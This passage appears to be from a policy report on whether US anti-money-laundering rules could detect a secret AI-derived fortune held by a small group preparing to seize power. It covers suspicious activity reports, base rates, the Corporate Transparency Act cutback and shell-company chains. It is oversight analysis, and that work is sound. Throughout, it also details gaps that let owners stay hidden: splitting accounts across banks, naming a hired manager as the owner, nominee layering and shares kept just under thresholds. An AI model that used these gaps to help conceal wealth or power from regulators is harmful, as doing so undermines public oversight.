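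Investing other people's money would also bring unwelcome publicity to a group that controls a money-making AI system. Advisers that register with the SEC, or report to it as exempt, must publish the names of their executives and of direct owners with 5% or more, a much lower threshold than the bank's. A company that trades only its own money does not have to make these disclosures, because it advises nobody. A group that wanted secrecy would therefore have good reason to trade only its own money, and its bank and broker would then be the only financial firms required to ask who was behind it.

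### Why the bank's knowledge is not the government's

A bank keeps the owners' names in its own files and does not routinely send them to FinCEN. Under the CDD Rule, it must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, and its records of how it verified each person for five years after it makes them. These files can be very useful to an investigator who starts late, perhaps after the company has emptied its account and dissolved.

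Investigators usually get the names from a suspicious activity report filed by the bank, or by demanding the file with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records. Government examiners also look at samples of customer files, but mainly to check that the bank follows its procedures. They would have no reason to question a complete and correct file on the five colleagues' company that listed one hired manager as the only beneficial owner.

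An investigator must know which bank to send a subpoena to, and the United States has no central index of bank accounts like those EU countries must keep. If the group held its money through six companies at six banks, each bank would have a separate file, possibly naming a different manager, and no official would automatically see the files together. Congress meant the ownership register to help by letting investigators look up a company's owners without first finding its bank.

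## How suspicious activity is noticed, reported and read

A suspicious activity report (SAR) may be the government's first sign that a fortune exists, because banks send these reports without being asked.

### From an alert to a report

Suppose the five colleagues told their bank that their company would earn about $50,000 a month in consulting fees. For six months it does. In the seventh month the account receives $4 million, and most of it immediately goes to two companies only a few weeks old.

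The bank's monitoring software would probably flag the activity first. These systems often apply fixed rules, such as a limit on how far receipts may exceed the customer's forecast, and they produce many false alarms (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025, *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*). After an alert, an analyst reads the customer's file, looks at related payments and may ask the company to explain. If the analyst finds an ordinary explanation, the matter usually ends there. A case that leads to a report takes about two hours on average, and a complex one can take 21 hours, according to benchmarks cited in the same paper.

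The analyst's decision depends on a legal test, set out in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file a SAR if a transaction, or several taken together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- **Criminal money.** The funds come from illegal activity, or someone is moving them to disguise illegal funds, including who owns or controls them.
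- **Evasion.** Someone has designed the transaction to get around the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law behind most US anti-money-laundering rules. Structuring cash withdrawals is the usual example.
- **No apparent reason.** The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The "no apparent reason" trigger matters most for AI-derived wealth, because the bank can act on it without evidence of a crime. The $4 million is unusual for a small consultancy, and the quick transfers have no obvious purpose, so the bank would have to report both unless it found a good explanation. Almost any payment by such a group would exceed the $5,000 threshold.

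The bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), counted from the day it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has not identified a suspect by then, it may take up to 30 more. For urgent matters, such as ongoing laundering, it must also telephone a law-enforcement agency immediately. A backlog of unread alerts can add weeks, because the count does not start until the bank notices the activity. The rule does not require the bank to hold the payment or close the account, although it may decide to. A SAR can therefore expose hidden wealth, but it does not itself stop the owners from spending it while officials decide whether to read the report.

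The duty of secrecy covers anything that would reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists, and bank staff must refuse to hand one over even if a private litigant subpoenas it. The law protects them from lawsuits over what they report. A bank may still ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of funds without breaking SAR secrecy, as regulators confirmed in September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Such questions can make a careful customer wary, as Dennis Hastert's case suggests.

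More kinds of firm must file SARs than must identify beneficial owners. SAR filers include casinos, insurers, money services businesses and some lenders, as well as banks, brokers and mutual funds. Investment advisers will not have to file SARs until 2028 at the earliest.

### What would look odd about an AI fortune

A bank compares each payment with what it knows about the customer and, in practice, with what similar businesses do. Judging from the rule's wording, only some features of a fast-growing AI fortune would attract attention.

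| What the bank sees | Why it might cause an alert | What would probably satisfy an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income 80 times the forecast | Out of character for this customer | A signed contract or a broker's statement |
| Millions in income but almost no payroll | Most companies with this income employ people | Evidence that the company trades for itself or sells software |
| Thousands of small payments from many countries | Some frauds produce the same pattern | Evidence of an online service with real customers |
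| Money passing quickly through several new companies | No visible business purpose | Loan or investment papers, and perhaps the names of the new companies' owners |
| Large bills for computing | Little reason for an alert | A description of the company as an AI business |
| Steady profits from a brokerage account | Little reason for an alert | A description of the company as a trading firm |

Rapid transfers between new companies are the hardest of these to explain, because commercial success doesn't account for them. Size and speed are much easier to explain, because a small company that earns a great deal and spends heavily on computing matches the popular idea of a successful AI start-up, and trading firms with few staff and irregular profits already exist.

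The description the owners gave when they opened the account therefore matters a great deal, but even an accurate one might reveal little. An analyst could hardly tell a slightly better trading model from one that nobody else has, and the rule doesn't require anyone to try. The test also doesn't cover what the owners plan to do with the money, unless a particular payment looks suspicious. SARs are more likely to expose a group that lied to its bank or moved its money strangely than one that earned its money lawfully and described its business accurately.

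Spreading the money among several banks makes the pattern harder to see, since each bank sees only part of it. US law lets financial firms that register with FinCEN share information with each other to identify money laundering or terrorist activity, but a bank that sees nothing wrong has no reason to contact another one. More than 7,200 firms had registered by fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but only about 65,500 SARs that year, roughly 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing.

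### Who reads the reports

Once the bank files, the SAR goes into FinCEN's database. Financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, or about 19,000 per working day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for 2025, apparently because it counts differently. Slightly more than half of those came from banks and credit unions.

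Nobody has to read any particular SAR. The 464 federal, state and local agencies with access can search the database, but there appears to be no published figure for the share of SARs that anyone opens. One reason is that the agencies largely do not record how they use the reports, which the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks how effective their reports are.

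From 2014 to 2023, law-enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of the reports on large cash transactions in FinCEN's search portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The share for suspicious activity reports (SARs) is probably higher, since a bank files a cash report automatically but files a SAR only after someone has judged the activity suspicious. In Denmark, firms submitted more than 80,000 suspicion reports in 2023, and fewer than half received any follow-up, according to official figures that Axelsen and colleagues cite.

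FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data by American agencies in fiscal 2025, all but 2.5 million of them through the agencies' own connected systems. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, searched it in 94% of their cases. However, only 11.7% of the investigations they opened that year began with a filing in FinCEN's data, and roughly one in ten began with a SAR. At the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a SAR or a cash report, as were 27.4% of those into public corruption. These figures are good evidence that the reports help investigators, but they do not measure how many useful reports nobody read.

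The IRS figures are discouraging for finding a hidden AI fortune, because SARs seem to help most when an investigator already has a suspect. Catching a group that nobody suspects would depend on the much rarer case in which the report comes before the investigation. A SAR can also contain only the names that the bank knows. For the five colleagues' company, that might be just the name of a hired manager, so an investigator who later searched the SARs for one of the five could find nothing.

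Investigators can also have FinCEN ask financial firms whether they hold accounts for a named person or company, under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 subjects, and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per subject. This partly makes up for the lack of a central index of US bank accounts. But investigators need credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering to make a request, so the power would be of little use against a fortune that is large and secret but lawful.

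### Why almost every alert would be false

Even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alerts when its targets are so rare. Suppose that US banks have ten million company customers, and that ten of these belong to groups secretly building AI fortunes to gain power. A detector that flags 90% of the groups' companies and only 1% of the others would find nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 100,000 ordinary companies. Only about one alert in 11,000 would be true. At two hours per alert, checking them all would take 100 analysts about a year.

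In general, the share of alerts that are true is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of customers that belong to such groups, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of ordinary customers that it flags by mistake. Because *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. A detector with a perfect *s* would find only one more group.

| Ordinary companies flagged by mistake | False alerts | True alerts | Share that are true |
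|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 |

Analysts would improve these odds. If they dismissed 99% of the 100,000 false alerts and kept eight of the nine true ones, the banks would send FinCEN about 1,000 mistaken reports and eight correct ones. But those eight would be among some 4.8 million SARs a year, or one in 600,000, and nothing would distinguish them from reports of ordinary suspected fraud.

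Narrowing the search first helps much more. Suppose investigators had good reason to think that such a group's company would have fewer than ten employees and income above $50 million, and that 10,000 of the ten million companies fit this description, including all ten they are looking for. The original detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would then flag nine of the groups' companies and about 100 others, so one alert in twelve would be true. All these numbers are invented, and the hard part in practice is knowing which description to use. Banks can learn from decades of drug and fraud cases, but there is no comparable set of confirmed cases of hidden AI wealth for training or testing a detector.

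### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

US officials have been trying to reduce the number of unnecessary reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and four other regulators issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which does not change the law but corrects some practices that banks had come to treat as legal requirements. A bank need not file a SAR just because a cash transaction is close to $10,000, unless it has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade cash-reporting requirements. It also need not record why it decided not to file.

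The guidance on repeat reviews matters more for a fortune that grows quickly. Since 2000 FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and many took this to mean they had to review the customer again after each SAR. The guidance says they don't have to, as long as their ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to detect and report such activity. A company that the bank first reported because of $4 million could therefore reach $400 million without a scheduled second review. Good monitoring should still detect the growth, but by then the bank might regard large sums as normal for that customer.

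FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on anti-money-laundering programmes separates designing a programme from carrying it out. To "establish" a programme, a firm needs suitable policies and risk assessments, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States and staff training. To "maintain" it, the firm must carry it out "in all material respects". A bank with a properly designed programme would face enforcement or other significant action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. FinCEN's examples of failing to carry out a programme include repeatedly ignoring warnings and using monitoring software that misses whole types of transaction or large volumes of them, but isolated minor lapses would not normally count.

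FinCEN would also gain influence over other regulators. Three federal bank supervisors would have to give it 30 days' notice before taking enforcement action, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many other banks, published its own version in July. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) explains that this version uses the same "significant or systemic" standard but leaves out FinCEN's review.

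Neither rule was final by late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals. The comment period on FinCEN's version closed in June, and the one on the Federal Reserve's closed in September. The Federal Reserve's rule would take effect twelve months after the final text, according to Orrick (2026), so it is unlikely to apply to banks before the end of 2027.

Supporters argue that compliance staff spend too much time on paperwork and reports that no investigator wants. FinCEN's director, Gacki (2026), told Congress that the agency does not want firms to spend time and money reporting activity "of little to no value to law enforcement". The base-rate example partly supports this, because if banks could stop filing reports that are almost certainly useless, investigators would have fewer to search through and analysts would have more time for strange cases. FinCEN also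 acknowledges in the proposal that no firm can detect every illicit transaction (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*), and a rule that punished every miss would encourage banks to report almost everything.

The main official objection comes from Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who voted against its proposal (Barr, 2026, *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs*). He objected that nobody has defined "significant or systemic", and he worried that examiners might find it harder to establish whether a bank was complying. The Federal Reserve asks in the proposal whether the phrase needs clarifying. Davis Polk, however, doubts that FinCEN's version would lighten banks' work much in practice.

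The House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged FinCEN to cut back SARs on kinds of transaction that rarely lead to law-enforcement action. That is sensible for familiar crimes, but hidden AI wealth is a new danger, and reports of it have no record of leading to action, so the reforms could remove its warning signs as noise. Agencies keep poor records of which SARs they use, which makes that mistake more likely. Under the reforms, missing a single AI group would probably also count as an isolated lapse, so a bank would have little to fear from regulators for missing one. It may have little to fear now, since regulators do not tell banks to look for such groups.

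One provision in the proposals could help by requiring banks to take account of national priorities, which the Treasury sets and must update at least every four years. In its review of fiscal 2025, FinCEN emphasised drug cartels, Iran, child exploitation and fraud. If the Treasury decided that secret AI-derived fortunes were a threat, it could add them to the priorities, and banks would then have to consider them in their risk assessments.

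Gacki said in July 2026 that the Treasury might also raise the dollar thresholds for SARs and cash reports, although the April proposal does not (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Even a SAR threshold ten times higher would be far below the sums in a fortune of this kind.

### What AI has changed in detection

Regulators hope that AI will help banks find more crime with less effort. In its April proposal, FinCEN encourages firms to consider machine learning and generative AI, and promises that responsible experiments will not by themselves increase the risk of enforcement. There is little published evidence that AI has improved detection at working banks. Axelsen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which machine learning reduced false alarms and improved accuracy. But they note that the decisions of many such models cannot be explained, which makes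 regulators and compliance officers reluctant to rely on them.

In their own study, they spent eight weeks working with a Danish financial start-up to build an AI agent system that checks customers, reviews alerts, investigates cases and drafts suspicion reports. They tried it on 816,227 transactions from game-related collections on OpenSea, the digital-art marketplace. Fixed rules scored the transactions and marked 4.5% of them as suspicious. The rules produced about 3.06 million alerts, more than the number of transactions, because one sale can trigger several alerts for both buyer and seller. The AI agents then turned alerts into structured case files. In one, the system described a new account that had repeatedly traded back and forth with the same seller for about $60 a time, and suggested that the trades might be fake.

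The alert counts measure how much the rules flagged, not how many criminals the system would catch or whether it would do better than a bank's existing software. Trades in game items are also a poor substitute for transactions in a company's bank account. The study is useful evidence that AI can take over much of the routine work between an alert and a report, but it does not show that AI improves detection.

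Automating routine reviews could still help. If an AI agent needed one minute of computing to review each of the 100,000 false alerts in the base-rate example, the reviews would take less than 1,700 hours of computing instead of 200,000 hours of people's time. A bank could then examine many more odd cases, including ones that current rules do not flag. The agent would still need criteria for what to look for, and it would have to judge documents that the customer supplied. FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 about fraudsters using deepfakes, realistic fake media made with AI. A group with a better model than the bank's could probably produce very convincing paperwork.

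## The US company-ownership register and its cutback, 2021 to 2026

The Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) covered more than 32 million companies when reporting of owners began in January 2024. Since March 2025 it has covered a few tens of thousands, all formed abroad.

### What the original law required

Before the CTA, people could generally form a US company without telling any government who owned it, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026). The CTA became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). It applied to corporations, limited liability companies (LLCs) and similar entities created by filing papers with a state office, and to foreign companies that registered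 to do business in a US state.

A company in scope had to give FinCEN the name, date of birth, address and identity-document number of every beneficial owner. Companies created from 2024 onwards also had to identify the "company applicant", the person who filed the formation papers. A company had 30 days to report any change in its beneficial owners.

The law counted a person as a beneficial owner if they owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The 25% test is close to the one banks apply. The control test was much broader than the banks' version, which covers only one manager. FinCEN's 2022 regulation included senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions such as major spending. A company had to report all of these people.

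The register was never open to the public. Under FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023), federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement could search it, while state and local police needed a court's authorisation. A bank could see a customer's entry only if the customer agreed. FinCEN planned to admit these users in stages, with banks last, so few people had much chance to use the data before the government cut the register back.

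Anyone who wilfully failed to report, or who reported false information, risked two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and a civil penalty of $500 (somewhat more after inflation) for each day the violation continued. The daily penalty comes to $182,500 a year, which is too little to worry the owners of a $100 million trading company, though it would worry a plumber. For the wealthier owners, the threat of prison mattered more. Prosecutors could also have charged someone for a false report even if the fortune itself was lawful.

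### An AI-rich firm under the original law

Congress exempted 23 kinds of organisation, according to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* (2026). Most of them, such as banks and listed companies, already answered to another regulator. Large operating companies were also exempt if they had more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in US receipts or sales on the previous year's tax return, and a physical office in the country. Congress presumably reasoned that a business with staff and an office is unlikely to be a shell company.

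A company that uses AI in place of staff would usually fail that test. The five colleagues' trading company might make $80 million a year with three employees, and it would have had to report for as long as it had so few. The law suited AI-derived wealth better than its drafters can have intended, because companies with fewer employees were more likely to have to report.

The control test would also have helped identify the five colleagues. Each owns 20%, which is below the 25% ownership threshold here too, but if they decide together how to use the model and where the profits go, each very probably has substantial influence over important decisions. A truthful report to FinCEN would then have named all five, plus the manager.

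The law worked less well for the same business organised in other ways. A fund was exempt if a registered investment adviser ran it and disclosed it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations* (2026) lists pooled investment companies among the exempt entities. A leading AI lab has far more than 20 employees, so it was also exempt, and so were its wholly owned subsidiaries. A chief executive who ran a secret trading operation through such a subsidiary would not have appeared in the register. Forethought's note about executives who hide economic power in subsidiaries describes much the same structure.

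| Company | Under the original law | Since the cutback |
|---|---|---|
| US trading company with three employees and five equal owners | Reports everyone with substantial control, probably all five | Reports nothing |
| US single-family office with four employees | Reports its owners and controllers | Reports nothing |
| Large US AI lab, or a subsidiary it wholly owns | Exempt | Reports nothing |
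| US hedge fund with a registered adviser | Usually exempt | Reports nothing |
| US company with only foreign owners | Reports its owners | Reports nothing |
| Foreign company registered in a US state, with American owners | Reports its owners | Reports the company's details but no owners |
| Foreign company registered in a US state, with foreign owners | Reports its owners | Reports its owners |
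| Foreign company not registered in any US state | Reports nothing | Reports nothing |

### How the government cut the register back

Companies that already existed in 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. Four weeks before that deadline, a federal judge in Texas barred the government from enforcing the law anywhere in the country, and a second Texas judge issued a similar order in January. The Supreme Court suspended the first order on 23 January 2025, and the second judge suspended his own on 18 February. FinCEN then gave most companies until 21 March.

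The revival lasted twelve days, until 2 March, when the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against US citizens, domestic companies or their owners, and that it would rewrite the reporting rule to cover only foreign companies. Until the rule changed, a domestic company that failed to file would still be breaking it but would not be punished.

FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule that took effect on 26 March 2025, exempted every company formed in the United States from the reporting requirement. Foreign companies no longer had to report any owner who is a US person. FinCEN skipped the usual advance consultation, arguing that companies would otherwise have spent money to meet a deadline that was about to disappear. It invited comments afterwards and intended to issue a final rule within the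 year.

The final rule came on 14 August 2026, three days after the Treasury announced it. It made the interim exemptions permanent and added a few more. For example, foreign companies no longer have to name an American who filed their registration papers, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

Published estimates differ on how many companies are still covered. The Associated Press report *Supreme Court allows small business registration rule to take effect*, published in The Indiana Lawyer, put the original number at 32.6 million. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) gives about 20,000 foreign companies after the interim rule, while Sidley reports that FinCEN estimated about 28,000 for the final rule. The second estimate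 came seventeen months after the first and may reflect new registrations or a different method. Either figure is less than 0.1% of the original total.

FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about domestic companies and US persons. It will search the database once for people who identified themselves with documents such as a US passport or driving licence. Some foreigners living in the United States have American driving licences, so FinCEN may delete a few of their records too. It does not expect to delete information about Americans filed after 10 February 2027, which is 180 days after it published the rule. That date is usually attached to the plan, but FinCEN has not promised to finish the deletions by then. It will announce on its website when it has finished but will not confirm individual deletions, according to Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues (2026),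 in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*.

### The dispute over burden and usefulness

The law lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if it finds that their reports would not serve the public interest and "would not be highly useful" to agencies fighting crime. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree, and both did.

The argument that the reporting rules burdened companies is fairly strong. In 2022 FinCEN estimated that the first round of reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour, or about $670 per company on average. Over five years, initial and updated reports together would cost about $8.9 billion a year. Most of the companies that had to report were small, and the Treasury argued that nearly all of them belong to honest people. The S Corporation Association's *Main Street Supports SCOTUS Review of CTA*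 (2026) quotes a letter in which more than 90 trade groups called the law "an unprecedented reporting regime" and objected to it on grounds of cost, privacy and states' rights. The privacy complaint has some force, because the database held home addresses and identity-document numbers for millions of people whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

FinCEN's finding on usefulness is weaker. In 2023 it wrote that the same database "will be highly useful" against criminals who hide behind shell companies. In the interim rule it reversed this judgement without citing any test of the data. It acknowledged that it had not yet been able to quantify the value of the lost reports, that its earlier estimates were partly speculative, and that the exemption could create risks of illicit finance. Supporters of the law had no good measurements either, because the register was barely in use before the cutback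 began.

The Treasury's main reassurance was that banks would keep asking company customers about their owners. Less than a year later, FinCEN's February 2026 order on repeat checks relaxed that duty too.

The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it, so a US company owned entirely by foreigners reports nothing. Yet the Treasury kept the reporting duty for foreign companies because it considers foreign ownership and control a greater risk to national security. The Treasury also relied on a finding by FATF, the body that sets international anti-money-laundering standards, that most of its cases with shell companies involved one in a foreign jurisdiction. But FATF's cases come from many countries, so the foreign company in some of them could well be American.

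Transparency groups make a broader objection. According to Leddy (2026), in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. said that the Treasury had frustrated investigations into drug cartels' finances, and the FACT Coalition warned that FATF might censure the United States in its current evaluation. Leddy also reports the Treasury's reply that the law requires it to balance useful information against burden, and that it may strike that balance differently from its critics.

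Neither side considered hidden AI wealth, and the legal test would give it little weight. Under the CTA, "useful" means useful against money laundering, terrorist financing, serious tax fraud and other crimes. If the register exposed a lawful fortune whose owners were preparing to seize power, that would not count as useful until they broke the law. The public-interest half of the test could cover this danger, but only if Treasury officials considered it.

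### The lawsuits

Small-business groups began trying to have the whole law struck down before the cutback. A federal judge in Alabama ruled for them in 2024, but the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the ruling on 16 December 2025. The court held that Congress may regulate anonymous company ownership because of its combined effect on interstate commerce. It also rejected the claim that the reports were an unreasonable search, comparing them with the reports on large cash transactions that the Supreme Court upheld in 1974.

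The challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and 25 states supported them in *Brief of Amici Curiae State of West Virginia and 24 Other States* (West Virginia Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Texas plaintiffs filed their own *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (Texas Top Cop Shop, 2026) without waiting for their appeals court to rule.

In its August brief, the Department of Justice argued that the CTA is constitutional, although the government had just stopped applying it to almost everyone. It also argued that the final rule had made the dispute much less important, and perhaps moot. The small-business group replied that a future administration could bring domestic reporting back, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear either case, as MLex's *Corporate Transparency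 Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reports. The refusal leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place but does not endorse the law.

On 27 October 2026 a group of mostly Democratic-led states sued in federal court in Oregon to overturn the cutback. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) puts the group at 20 states and the District of Columbia, while Singh's *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (2026) puts it at 21 states. In *Oregon v. Bessent*, the states argue that a power to exempt some companies does not extend to exempting nearly all of them. Oregon's attorney general says the rule removed 99.9% of businesses from the law and hampers state investigators who try to trace money, according to Nguyen's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters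 and Tax Cheats* (2026).

The outcome is hard to predict. The exemption clause covers "any entity or class of entities", which, read literally, could include all domestic companies. But Congress's definition begins with domestic companies, and it is odd to read one of its exceptions as permission to delete most of it. In August the Department of Justice still described the Treasury's exemption power as "unchallenged". The Oregon case had produced no reported ruling by early December.

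The states also want the court to stop the deletion, which they say would break federal record-keeping rules. Cherry Bekaert's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Small Businesses* (2026) notes that FinCEN is coordinating the deletion with the National Archives. This may be the most urgent part of the case for an investigator, because if the states win after the data is gone, existing companies can file again, but those that have dissolved in the meantime probably never will. It was unclear in late October whether the deletion had begun.

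Even if the states won and the court struck down both rules, the register might not refill quickly. The 2022 regulation would in principle apply again to about 32 million companies, but the government would probably appeal, and the Treasury could repeat its March 2025 promise not to penalise anyone for failing to file.

### What investigators can still use

The federal register still accepts reports from foreign companies that register in a US state, but only about owners who are not US persons. A foreign investment fund covered by the rule's special provisions has to name only one controlling person, or nobody if everyone in control is a US person. Someone investigating a group of foreign AI developers might find a useful entry in the register if the group had registered its foreign company in a US state.

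New York is the only state with its own ownership-reporting law in force, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its scope depends on the federal definitions, and the state applies it only to LLCs formed outside the United States. It therefore does almost nothing to fill the gap left by the federal cutback, although Debevoise notes that its scope could grow again if the federal rules changed.

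For a company like the five colleagues', tax returns are a better source than either register. An LLC with several owners is usually taxed as a partnership and sends the IRS a form for each partner, whatever the partner's share. An ordinary corporation must list each individual who directly owns 20% or more of its voting stock. Either return would name all five colleagues.

Tax information is slow to arrive and hard for other agencies to obtain. A calendar-year corporation that takes the standard extension could report its January 2026 income as late as October 2027. By then, a group with an eighteen-month lead in AI might have used up its advantage. Federal law also keeps returns confidential, and investigators of non-tax crimes normally need a court order to see them. The IRS could open a case itself, but it would need a reason to pick out a profitable company that had paid its taxes.

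Reports of property purchases are another possible source. In 2024 FinCEN issued a rule requiring professionals who handle property sales to report certain purchases of homes by companies and trusts, including the beneficial owners, when no regulated lender finances the deal. FinCEN later postponed the start from December 2025 to March 2026. According to BDO (2026), in August 2026 the United States was pausing or litigating certain rules that had been about to take effect, so an investigator should confirm that this one is in force before looking for reports. The rule matters less here than in a corruption case because it covers homes, and an AI group is more likely to want data centres, power stations and industrial land.

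### What the cutback costs in a search for AI wealth

Suppose an investigator opens the bank's report on the five colleagues' company and finds only the hired manager's name. With the original register, a federal investigator could have looked up the company the same day and, if it had reported honestly, found all five names. Searching for each name could then have shown the other companies that person controlled, including those whose banks had noticed nothing. Without the register, the investigator has to demand the bank's file and question the manager, or ask a court for the tax returns, and must repeat much of the work for every further company. That could easily add months. The manager might also warn the owners, who would not have been told about a search of the register.

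The search by personal name may be the greater loss. An AI company or an intelligence agency might suspect a particular researcher without knowing of any company the researcher owns. The register offered a way to find those companies from the researcher's name, and no other federal source does this as directly.

But even the full register would have done little to alert anyone to the fortune. It did not record a company's income, assets or line of business, so the five colleagues' company would have looked like any other with six people in charge. A bank, an informant or some other outside source, most likely one of the first two, would have had to raise suspicion. FinCEN also did not check whether the people a company named were its real owners, so a group prepared to risk prison could have filed a false report and might have gone undetected for years. The register would have been most useful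 against owners who wanted privacy but would not commit a crime to get it, and a group that had made its money lawfully might well be among them.

A later administration could restore domestic reporting without a new law, because the CTA is still in force. The Act's opponents want to remove that option by repealing it. The House Financial Services Committee was due to consider a repeal bill in 2026, according to Leddy in *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*. Restoring reporting would also take time, since the first register took three years to go from enactment to its first reports, and after the deletion a new one would start with almost no information about American owners.

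## Chains of shell companies and ownership registers abroad

A company's ownership record may name another company instead of a person. That second company may belong to a trust in a country where US investigators have no powers. Investigators call this layering, a word they also use for moving money through many accounts to hide its source.

### How a chain separates a person from an asset

Suppose a US trading company belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a Caribbean territory of the UK where many foreigners form companies. The BVI company's only shareholder is a nominee, someone who holds shares for another person or company. The nominee acts for a trustee in Jersey, a self-governing island under the British Crown, and the trustee manages the property for a few beneficiaries. Each of these arrangements is legal and has ordinary uses.

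The investigator needs a different document at each link. The US company's bank file or share ledger should name the BVI parent. The agent that formed the parent should have a file on its customer, but that file may identify only the nominee. The investigator then needs the agreement between the nominee and the trustee, followed by the trust deed and payment records, which show who benefits. One missing document can end the search. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out that pressure cannot produce a record nobody made, and one agent had told them that "no information is taken, so none can be given". They also note that police powers mostly stop at the border.

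Even if everyone cooperates, a request to a foreign authority often takes months. Three such requests in a row could outlast a one-year lead in AI. But a chain of shell companies also attracts attention. An annex to the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lists nominee shareholders and unusually complex ownership among the signs of a higher-risk customer. A European bank should therefore ask why a trading firm with three employees has four layers of owners.

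### When a 24% share counts

Suppose a woman owns 40% of a parent company, and the parent owns 60% of a trading company. Her indirect share of the trading company is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, or 24%, just below the 25% threshold that banks and many registers use. If she also held 2% of the trading company directly, her total would be 26%, above the threshold. In general, an owner's total share is the product of the percentages along each chain, added up over all the chains.

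Multiplying the percentages along a chain of companies gives an owner's share of the profits, but it can badly understate her power. A person with 60% of a company that has 60% of a second, which has 60% of a third, can outvote the other shareholders at every level, yet the product is only 21.6%. Most regimes therefore add a control test or use one instead.

| Regime | 40% of a parent that owns 60% | 60% at each of three links |
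|---|---|---|
| US bank rule, on the usual reading | 24%, so not an equity owner | 21.6%, so not an equity owner, though she may be the one manager named |
| UK register | Not counted, unless she controls the parent in another way | Counted as holding 60% |
| Germany at present | Not counted, unless she has comparable control | Counted |
| EU from July 2027 | 24% by multiplication, but probably counted because the parent has control | Counted through control |

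In the UK, if someone has a "majority stake" in a company, that company's whole holding in the company below counts as theirs. According to UK government guidance, a majority stake can mean most of the votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of the board. German practice forbids multiplying percentages along the chain and requires more than 50%, or comparable control, at each level, as Deloitte Legal explains.

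The new EU regulation combines the methods. The ownership test in Better Regulation's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) multiplies the shareholdings along each chain and adds the results, with a threshold of 25% or more. Firms must also check separately for control, whatever the result of the ownership test. Better Regulation's *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024) reproduces a further provision for chains that have ownership at one layer and control at another. This provision would probably cover the woman with 24%, since she has a large stake in a parent that controls the trading company.

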